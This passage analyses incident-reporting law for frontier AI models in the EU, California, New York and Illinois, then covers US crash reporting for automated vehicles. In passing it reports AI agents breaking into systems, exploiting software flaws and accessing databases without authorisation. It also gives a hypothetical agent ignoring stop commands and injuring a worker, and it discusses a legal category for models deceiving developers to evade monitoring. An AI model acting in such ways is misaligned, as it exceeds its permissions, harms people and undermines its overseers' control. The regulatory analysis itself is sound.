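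A bigger problem is that the definition's list of harms omits cyberattacks and stolen weights, even though the Code gives them their own deadline. Hennis compared the wiki episode with the list and found no clear match, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki filled with agents' messages falls far short of serious property damage.

The clause on fundamental rights is too broad if read literally, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly reveals or invents personal details unlawfully at times, and each case could count as a serious incident. The European Commission addressed the equivalent problem for high-risk systems by interpreting the clause to include a "large scale" requirement, but its draft guidance expressly excludes the Article 55 duty. Model providers will probably apply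 the requirement anyway, and the AI Office seems unlikely to object, given the number of reports it would otherwise receive.

Companies are deciding for themselves which incidents count as serious. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face but filed no formal report on RubyGems or the wiki, from which Euractiv infers that it may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A narrow reading is defensible on the text of Article 3(49). But it means the AI Office can learn of unexpected behaviour by a leading company's agents from outside researchers, which a duty to report exists largely to prevent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents there had been.

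### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose a developer in Paris has signed the Code and sells a model with systemic risk. On Monday 1 March 2027 its security team notices that somebody has used an engineer's login to move a large amount of data out of the network. On Wednesday 3 March the team finds from the logs that the data included the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run a copy of the model.

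The Code treats this as exfiltration, which its glossary defines as the model itself or an unauthorised person accessing the weights or transferring them from secure storage. Access alone is enough, so the company would have to report even if it could not prove that the thief had copied anything. The first report is due five days after the company becomes aware, which is Monday 8 March. If the team already had good reason on Monday 1 March to suspect that the stolen data included the weights, the safer date is Saturday 6 March.

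A company that has not signed the Code could argue, with some force, that it need not report the theft. Nobody has been hurt, no AI system has malfunctioned, and the theft is not obviously serious harm to property, since the company can still use its weights. Because the Act's definition overrides the Code's wording, the five-day limit arguably applies only to breaches that also cause a listed harm. The argument is weak for a signatory, because the Code lists the theft of weights as an example of an event that signatories must report, and the argument would leave that example with almost no effect.

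The company files its report on Friday 5 March. It gives the dates, names the model, describes how the thief used the login and lists the logs it has kept. It says it knows of no harm so far. It has cancelled the login and moved the remaining copies of the weights, and it recommends that the AI Office ask large hosting companies to watch for anyone offering the model.

The first update is due by Friday 2 April. Before then, on Tuesday 30 March, Spanish police tell the company that criminals used a copy of the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and that a patient died after the hospital had to turn an ambulance away. The Act's list includes deaths, and the link to the model, though indirect, is at least reasonably likely. The company should treat this as a new incident with its own ten-day limit, which ends on Friday 9 April. It can't include the death in its report on the theft,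 because the two incidents are not similar. It should also send its report on the death to the Spanish authority, since "as appropriate" must surely include the country where the patient died.

The company cannot get the weights back, but it can still resolve the theft in the Code's sense by securing its storage and reassessing what criminals could do with the model. If it finishes on Thursday 22 April, the final report on the theft is due by Monday 21 June. The eighth item on the form is for the model's outputs that led to the incident. There were none, so the company can describe the stolen login and the failed safeguards there instead. It must keep the file until at least June 2032, or longer if the case of the hospital death is still producing documents.

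## Reporting a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents. In these states, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a report even if nobody has been harmed. New York and Illinois copied most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, often word for word, so a developer can treat the three laws as one procedure with some differences between states.

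California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027. New York's duty is in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). Illinois's duty is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026.

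| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
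| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |

### Which developers must report

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer does after the original training run. In California and New York, the developer must also have used that much computing power itself, or intend to, so a company that adapts somebody else's open model doesn't have to count the computing used to train that model. Illinois's wording is looser on this point but probably means the same.

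A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties in these laws fall on large developers, as Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes about Illinois, but all three laws require every frontier developer to report incidents. A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes reporting as a duty of "any frontier model developer". A start-up with no revenue that trains one model above the threshold must file the same reports as the biggest companies, although only large developers face penalties for failing to file them.

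The incident also has to involve a frontier model. If one of the developer's smaller models causes the incident, California and Illinois only encourage a report, and New York's law does not address the case. A company that learns to train very capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations may therefore have no duty to report. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature recognized that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a given company. The yearly review doesn't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident.

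Where the incident happens matters little. New York's law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A model sold nationwide meets that test, so an injury it causes in Texas can be reportable in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's law has no such limit and may apply to developers based elsewhere. Illinois's reporting section has no such limit either. Only New York has a research exemption, which covers academic work at universities in the state and Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

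### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws list the same four kinds of event:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

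Whether a developer must report a theft of weights depends on what the thieves do later, which the developer is badly placed to know. A theft in March might become reportable in September, when the police trace a death to the stolen copy. Property damage alone, however large, doesn't make a theft reportable. The legislature evidently chose this, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident again in its chapter on whistleblowers, and there a theft of weights also counts if it damages property. That second definition helps decide which employees are protected and doesn't widen what the company must report.

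A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The laws exclude risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

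On the natural reading, such a risk has materialised only when the harm passes one of the two thresholds. If somebody used a model's advice to make a nerve agent and killed 40 people, the developer would apparently have nothing to report. One could argue that the risk of a much larger attack had partly materialised, and a cautious developer would surely file a report. But the law should require a report of such an attack rather than rely on the developer's caution.

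The wording on loss of control is broader in one respect, because it covers bodily injuries that are not serious, such as a broken finger. As AI agents come to run more machinery, this is probably the part of the definition most likely to produce reports. However, none of the laws defines "loss of control", and many harms don't involve it. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and he does, the chatbot has only answered messages, as it normally does. His death would not seem to fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident. In the EU, where indirect harm counts, it could well be a serious incident.

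Deception is reportable even if it hurts nobody, but only if it meets three conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count. It must do so to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale just described. The developer decides whether it shows that risk, and can often argue that the model was too weak, or the episode too small, to do so. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could be reportable in California only as deception.

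In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They consider these serious, documented concerns and expect such incidents to become more frequent. They also conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Yet most incidents of the kind they describe would fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Faster deadlines or better forms will do little to get the government that information while the definition stays this narrow.

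### From discovery to reasonable belief

California gives developers 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the law doesn't define discovery. It could mean learning about the event or establishing that the event meets the legal definition. On the second reading, a developer still investigating whether a loss of control caused an injury has not yet discovered the incident, and the law sets no limit on how long the investigation may take.

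"Reasonable belief" is an easier standard to meet. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. Because the test depends on what the developer knew, the developer can't gain time by postponing the meeting where it would reach that conclusion. The facts must support every part of the definition. An unexplained injury near a robot that runs on the model is probably not enough, but the same injury plus a log of ignored commands probably is.

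New York also uses this test, but adds the alternative of counting the 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident has occurred. The sensible reading is that whichever comes first starts the deadline, since otherwise a company could avoid the reasonable-belief test by delaying its determination. But the word "or" lets a developer argue that a report within 72 hours of its formal determination is on time, whatever it knew before. Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the first version of the Act mentioned only the determination, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The argument may make little practical difference, because the same facts will usually start the 72 hours in Illinois, which doesn't offer the alternative.

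Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 February 2027 a customer tells a developer that an agent running on its frontier model kept a warehouse crane moving after staff had ordered it to stop, and that a worker broke an arm. By 11 a.m. the developer has the logs, which show that the agent ignored several stop commands. Its engineers finish ruling out a fault in the crane at 5 p.m. on Thursday. The Illinois and New York reports are due at 11 a.m. that day, six hours before the engineers finish, though New York's is due at 5 p.m. on Sunday if the developer counts from its determination that an incident occurred. California's is due on 16 February if discovery is counted from Monday, or 19 February if it is counted from Thursday. The developer would do best to send all the reports on Thursday morning and say that it is still examining the crane.

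The developer has less time if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. That authority need not be the office that receives ordinary reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the 24 hours as a shorter deadline for reporting to the state.

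A developer that has called the police should still file the ordinary report. The law firm Wiley reads New York's law this way in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois text clearly supports the same reading. In California and New York, the ordinary duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so someone could argue that the urgent notice replaces the report, but the report is so short that there is little to gain from that argument.

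The 24-hour rule applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, and for most kinds of incident that means somebody has already been injured or killed. If the crane were swinging out of control above a crowd but had not yet hit anyone, the rule would not require the developer to alert anybody, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. The rule is therefore mainly useful when a danger continues after the first injury.

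None of the three laws requires developers to search for incidents the way the EU's Code does. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Smaller frontier developers have no such obligation, so some of their incidents may go unnoticed and unreported.

### What the report contains and where it goes

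In all three states, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The reporting channels must also record whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The states do not require the cause, the number of people harmed or what the developer is doing about it, all of which the EU's Code requires at some stage.

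In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. New York could change this by regulation, since its new office has the power to consider further reporting requirements, including for information from after an incident. Governor Hochul had promised in her memo that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The final Act doesn't contain that provision, but the developer can presumably still describe those limits in its plain statement.

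In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois, developers must report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

New York had to create a new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which sits in the Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes the plans for it. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November it opened the RAISE Portal. Large frontier developers must register there by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act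 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Registration includes the names of three contacts at the company, so DIGIT will know whom to call when a report is unclear.

Each state must provide a channel through which both developers and the public can report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Public reporting could matter more than it seems, because outside researchers have already disclosed incidents that a developer had not. All three states exempt reports from their public records laws.

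### How New York cut back its first version

New York originally enacted a much broader duty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, required developers to report every "safety incident". This meant either actual "critical harm" or any of the following, if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm:

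- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

A developer whose model weights were stolen would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division if the theft showed an increased risk of harm, even if nobody had been injured.

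Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. On 27 March 2026, about a week after the article was due to take effect, she signed the amendment, which repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text close to California's. Morrison Foerster lists three changes: the revenue threshold, lower penalties and a later start. The new definition matters more than any of these to anyone who has to report incidents, because it usually won't require a developer to report a theft of weights or a runaway agent that hurt nobody, whereas the old one often would have.

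The amendment broadened New York's law in two ways. The first version covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, while the final one covers any frontier developer. The amendment also lowered the threshold for catastrophic harm from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an alert published months after the old figures were repealed, still gives both as current New York law.

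Having one definition in three states helps a company that has 72 hours to decide whether an event qualifies. But the states could also have had a single definition by adopting New York's, and they would then have learned of many more incidents before anyone was hurt. However, its phrase "other than at the request of a user" might have covered much of the ordinary behaviour of AI agents, and the requirement of demonstrable evidence would have been the only filter.

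Counsel Stack, a legal research service, has a copy of California's reporting section with the same wording as the text enacted in 2025. The New York State Senate's online copy of New York's article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), dates from 3 April 2026, just after the amendment.

### When the Illinois duties start

Law firms describe the timing of Illinois's requirements differently. In *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* (2026), MS Law Group expected most operational requirements to start by 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules in 2027 and the safety framework and audits in 2028, but gives no start date for incident reporting. Wilson Sonsini puts most provisions in 2027.

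The statute supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. Section 99 brings the Act into force on 1 January 2027. Only the safety framework, in Section 10(a), and the annual independent audit, in Section 10(d), have later dates, and neither starts before 1 January 2028. The duty to report incidents, in Section 15, has no separate date, so it starts on 1 January 2027, as do the public reports on new models and the regular summaries of risks from internal use.

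Large developers will therefore have to report critical safety incidents to Illinois for a year before the state requires them to have a written process for identifying such incidents. This should cause few problems, because California already requires such a process.

### If a federal rule takes over

Each state allows a federal rule to substitute for its own. In California and New York, the office that receives the reports may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting requirements substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal rule need not require reports to the state. Once a developer declares to the office that it will follow the designated federal standard, it complies with the state's reporting duty for as long as it meets that standard, and violates state law if it does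 not.

Illinois's version is broader but harder to use. Its agency must designate federal rules that qualify, and a developer that follows one complies with the entire Act, not just the part on incidents. But the federal rule must also require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's own, a condition that neither California nor New York imposes.

No obvious candidate for designation exists so far. The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 fits his administration's preference for voluntary engagement with companies, according to Wilson Sonsini. A voluntary federal standard could still qualify, because the clause covers guidance documents. A company that declared its intent to follow such a standard would then face state penalties for departing from it, even though the federal government could not enforce it. California's law also does not apply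 where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

Even a binding federal rule might save developers little work. New York requires developers that use the federal route to send its office a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authority. If the rule didn't include audits, they would also have to keep filing in Illinois, so they could drop only California's report.

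## Reporting crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles in the United States

The federal government has so far left incident reporting for frontier models to the states, but it has required crash reports for automated vehicles since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, issued its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving under set conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout. Companies have since filed thousands of reports, and NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently to drop requirements that had proved of little use.

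### An order to named companies

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order under the existing federal vehicle safety statute, which lets it "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". The statute covers motor vehicle equipment, and NHTSA treats both kinds of driving system as such equipment. Using an order let NHTSA act without the public consultation that a regulation would have needed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, objects that a duty soon to cover most new cars should go through that process. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, and the current version runs only until April 2028.

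The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it and serves with it. There were 108 at first, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and there are now 106. The list in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as Bosch, the chip company Nvidia and many start-ups. Car owners and independent dealers don't have to report. Because the order names the companies it covers, they don't have to work out whether it applies to them, as providers must under the AI Act's high-risk categories. But a new company has no duty to report under the order until NHTSA adds it to the list.

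Carmakers already had to send NHTSA "early warning" reports, but they file these only quarterly and only after somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). The reports don't identify which vehicles had automation, and companies that operate automated vehicles but don't make them don't have to file.

### Which crashes count

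A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. The system counts as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and failed. NHTSA looks back 30 seconds because a driver needs time to take over and may be confused about who is driving. Without such a window, a crash would not be reportable if the system had returned control to the driver one second before impact.

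The carmakers' alliance wants to shorten the window from 30 seconds to five, which it says is the European limit. At 65 miles an hour a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the longer window includes some crashes unrelated to the system. But a five-second window would miss crashes in which the driver took control six seconds before impact and could not get out of a situation that the system had created. NHTSA kept the 30-second window, partly so that new reports remain comparable with old ones.

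A "crash" is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes sharply and the two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi is involved if it contributed to the collision or allegedly did.

The deadline runs from "notice", which NHTSA defines as information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint, whether or not the company has verified it. A company therefore can't postpone its report by investigating first, which avoids most of the arguments over what counts as "aware" under the EU's rules or "discovering" under California's. However, some early reports are wrong as a result.

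| Most serious consequence of the crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 days | 5 days |
| Transport of anyone to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away of a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
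| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage in other crashes | No report | No report |

A crash's consequences count no matter which vehicle or person suffers them. If a car with Level 2 assistance hits a van and only the van's air bags go off, the carmaker must report the crash. The five days are calendar days, and a five-day deadline that falls on a Sunday does not move, but a monthly deadline moves to the next business day. A company that lacks some of the facts must file what it has and explain what is missing. After a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the month after it learns something materially new about any of nine items, such as the severity of the injuries or whether the system was engaged. Monthly reports need no updates, but a crash can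 later require a five-day report if, for example, the company learns that somebody went to hospital.

### What the amendments changed

The original order required companies to report a serious crash within one calendar day of receiving notice of it and to update the report on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). Companies also had to report all other ADS crashes monthly, and to file a report even for months with nothing to report.

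The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed within weeks and did not change the substance of the original. The second amendment, in force from May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Crashes involving a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user still had to be reported within one day.

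The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. In the months before it there had been speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recalls. Instead NHTSA kept the structure and made several cuts:

- **The one-day report and its ten-day update.** Companies had needed staff on call every weekend and holiday, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. It also found that most companies contacted it directly, and at once, after a particularly noteworthy crash.
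- **Duplicate reports.** When a robotaxi crashed, its operator, its manufacturer and the developer of its software might all have had to report. The extra reports rarely helped an investigation, and sometimes caused confusion about whether there had been one crash or two. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.
- **Empty monthly reports.** A company with no crashes files nothing.
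- **Some minor crashes.** An ADS crash with damage of $1,000 or less is no longer reportable if another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which somebody bumps into a stationary robotaxi, because these seldom point to a defect. Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only listed consequence also dropped out.

The most useful of these lessons for other AI laws concerns the one-day deadline. Such a short deadline burdens every company, including on weekends, and is justified only if the authority has staff ready to act on a report the next morning. New York and Illinois, which set 72-hour deadlines, should perhaps consider this. NHTSA's other reason for dropping the one-day deadline is weaker because it relies on companies contacting the agency voluntarily, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to do so.

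In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the new exemptions. It also complained that the amendment did little about companies that report too few crashes.

### The 2026 renewal

A federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks it. The office approved collection of the crash reports for three years in March 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on renewing the approval. It received fourteen, four of them from the same person, and most supported the renewal but asked for changes. In May it announced, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that it would seek approval for another three years with the order unchanged.

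That notice has the best available figures on what the duty costs. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and allows two hours for each: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer. It estimates the total at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version, and about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company.

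The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this estimate far too low, because a carmaker has to examine every crash it hears of to find out which ones to report. Carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year from 2018 to 2022 under the older early-warning rules. Most new cars will soon have Level 2 assistance, so the share of crashes that need checking will grow. The alliance is probably right, since none of NHTSA's categories covers time spent on crashes that turn out not to be reportable. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would average about $220,000 per company, which is little for a carmaker, though it might be a lot for a start-up.

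The alliance also asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting entirely, exempt minor ADS damage, count deadlines in business days and prevent states from running separate reporting schemes. It argued that owners' complaints and early-warning reports would still reveal defects in Level 2 systems. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and it had already explained why the early-warning reports were too slow and too vague. The alliance's case for dropping Level 2 reporting seems weak. Its case on the $1,000 threshold is stronger, because repairing light damage to a car covered in sensors can easily cost more than that.

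Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal but wanted a stricter duty. Its main complaint was about "notice". It cited an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, into two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the data link to send information about crashes. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks after the crash, from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when the investigators called. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles be required to identify and report crashes.

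NHTSA kept its definition, correctly noting that notice can come from any source, not only the car's data link. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a broad definition doesn't help if no notice arrives, and under the present rule a carmaker that builds a better data link has to file more reports. Consumer Reports also cited its own survey, in which 89 percent of American adults said that self-driving companies should have to report collisions. That is weaker evidence for its proposal, because the question concerned self-driving vehicles and the problem is worst with Level 2.

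### What the published data can show

NHTSA publishes the reports online every month. It removes personal details and blacks out anything that companies claim is confidential, which can include the account of the crash. It expects 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year, and says the Level 2 figure is in line with what it has received since June 2025.

These figures can't be used to compare the safety of ADS and Level 2 vehicles. Nearly half of the ADS reports, about 2,615, are monthly reports of minor damage, which companies don't have to file for Level 2. Even among serious crashes, the ADS count includes tow-aways and the Level 2 count does not. More importantly, companies don't report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. A company with many crashes may just drive many more miles than its rivals. Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but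 it refused. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare technologies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

Crash detection also varies. NHTSA explains on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which has data up to 15 May 2026, that ADS vehicles usually carry many sensors and send detailed records, so their operators hear of crashes quickly. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and some can't transmit useful data. Their manufacturers depend on owners to contact them and mention that the system was on. One carmaker may therefore report more crashes than another only because its cars have a better data link, and readers can't tell from the published files how many crashes are missing.

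The data also have more technical problems. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies labelled Level 2 systems as ADS and others did the reverse. NHTSA is still working with them to correct this. Reports that don't identify the system go into a separate file and are left out of the charts. Two companies may still report the same crash if their information differs. NHTSA gives such reports a shared incident number, but this can fail if one of them has a wrong or missing vehicle identification number. First reports may be incomplete, and companies must report new facts they receive but need not look for them. Comparisons over time also have to account for the rule change in June 2025.

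The data are much better for finding individual problems. If several reports describe the same model of car hitting stationary vehicles at night, NHTSA has a reason to investigate, whatever the crash rate per mile. But it can't conclude from a lack of reports that a system is safe.

### California's collision and disengagement reports

The California DMV issues permits to test automated vehicles on the state's roads or offer rides in them, and it can attach reporting duties to those permits. Its rules don't cover Level 2 cars because they need a human to monitor them. Until 2026, the main duties fell on companies with testing permits. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, they had ten days to report to the DMV any collision originating from the operation of the vehicle that caused any damage, injury or death.

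Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California also had to report their disengagements once a year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as deactivations of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safe operation required it. The press and some investors divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and used the results to rank the companies.

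The companies disliked the measure, with some reason. Each company judged for itself whether safe operation "required" a takeover. A firm that told its test drivers to take over at the first doubt would look worse than one that told them to wait, so the measure gave companies a reason to test less cautiously. Researchers could not compare the results because a mile on an empty suburban road is much easier than a mile in central San Francisco, and a company could improve its ratio by moving its tests. A company that had moved from testing to driverless passenger service had no driver in the car to disengage the system.

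The DMV came to agree, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) for a new set of rules that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights because they included precautionary and routine interventions. It announced the rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Companies now report system failures instead of disengagements. For a test vehicle, a system failure is a case in which the test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. The new measure no longer penalizes companies for caution, but it may leave out some driving errors. If every sensor and computer is working normally but the car misjudges a cyclist's speed and the test driver brakes, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that it has nothing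 to report. A regulator would want to know about this kind of error. Separate reports of certain braking events may catch some of these cases.

For vehicles already in commercial use, the duties are in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Every quarter, companies must report:

- the miles that each vehicle drove in autonomous mode;
- each "immobilisation" of a driverless vehicle, broadly a case in which it gets stuck and a person has to intervene;
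- each system failure in a Level 3 car, which drives itself but needs a human ready to take over.

Manufacturers of privately owned cars may leave out the dates, places and vehicle numbers. The mileage reports fill the largest gap in the federal data, at least for one state, because a researcher with access to them could calculate crashes per mile.

The DMV has replaced its own collision reporting criteria for commercial vehicles with the federal ones. A company must send it the full federal crash report by the federal deadline. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements continue to apply in California. NHTSA has said it wants to replace the patchwork of state rules, and California's approach at least spares companies a second set of definitions. It also gives the DMV the parts of a report that a company has marked as confidential, which NHTSA says it can't legally share with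 states. The DMV can ask for more, including video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the impact, which the company must keep for three years. Companies must also tell the DMV when they have had no collisions, although NHTSA has abolished the equivalent report.

The DMV can now learn of problems that companies might not choose to report. Since July 2026 a police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand information about possible violations or risky behaviour, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). An online video or a credible complaint from the public is enough to prompt a demand.

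### A worked example: a scraped door

On the evening of Monday 30 November 2026, a driverless robotaxi in commercial service in San Francisco pulls out of a parking space and scrapes the door of a parked car. A woman sitting in the car seems unhurt. The robotaxi's sensors record the contact, so the company has notice at once, and it expects the repair to cost $600.

None of the five-day criteria applies. The damage is below $1,000, but the robotaxi struck another vehicle, so the company must send NHTSA a monthly report by Tuesday 15 December. If it had first heard of the scrape a day later, on 1 December, the deadline would have been 15 January. It sends the same report to the California DMV by the same date, using the DMV's template. It must keep the sensor data until 30 November 2029.

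A police officer who saw the robotaxi pull out issues a notice of noncompliance on the spot. The company has until Thursday evening to send the notice to the DMV, so the state will probably learn of the traffic violation well before it gets the crash report. If the robotaxi then won't move and an employee has to drive it away, that probably also counts as an immobilisation, which the company must include in its next quarterly report.

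On Tuesday 1 December the woman calls to say that her neck began to hurt overnight and that an ambulance took her to hospital. Even if the company doubts that a scrape at walking speed injured her, it has notice of alleged hospital treatment and must report the allegation. Both reports are now due five days after the call, on Sunday 6 December. Under the rules before June 2025, the federal report would have been due on Wednesday 2 December.

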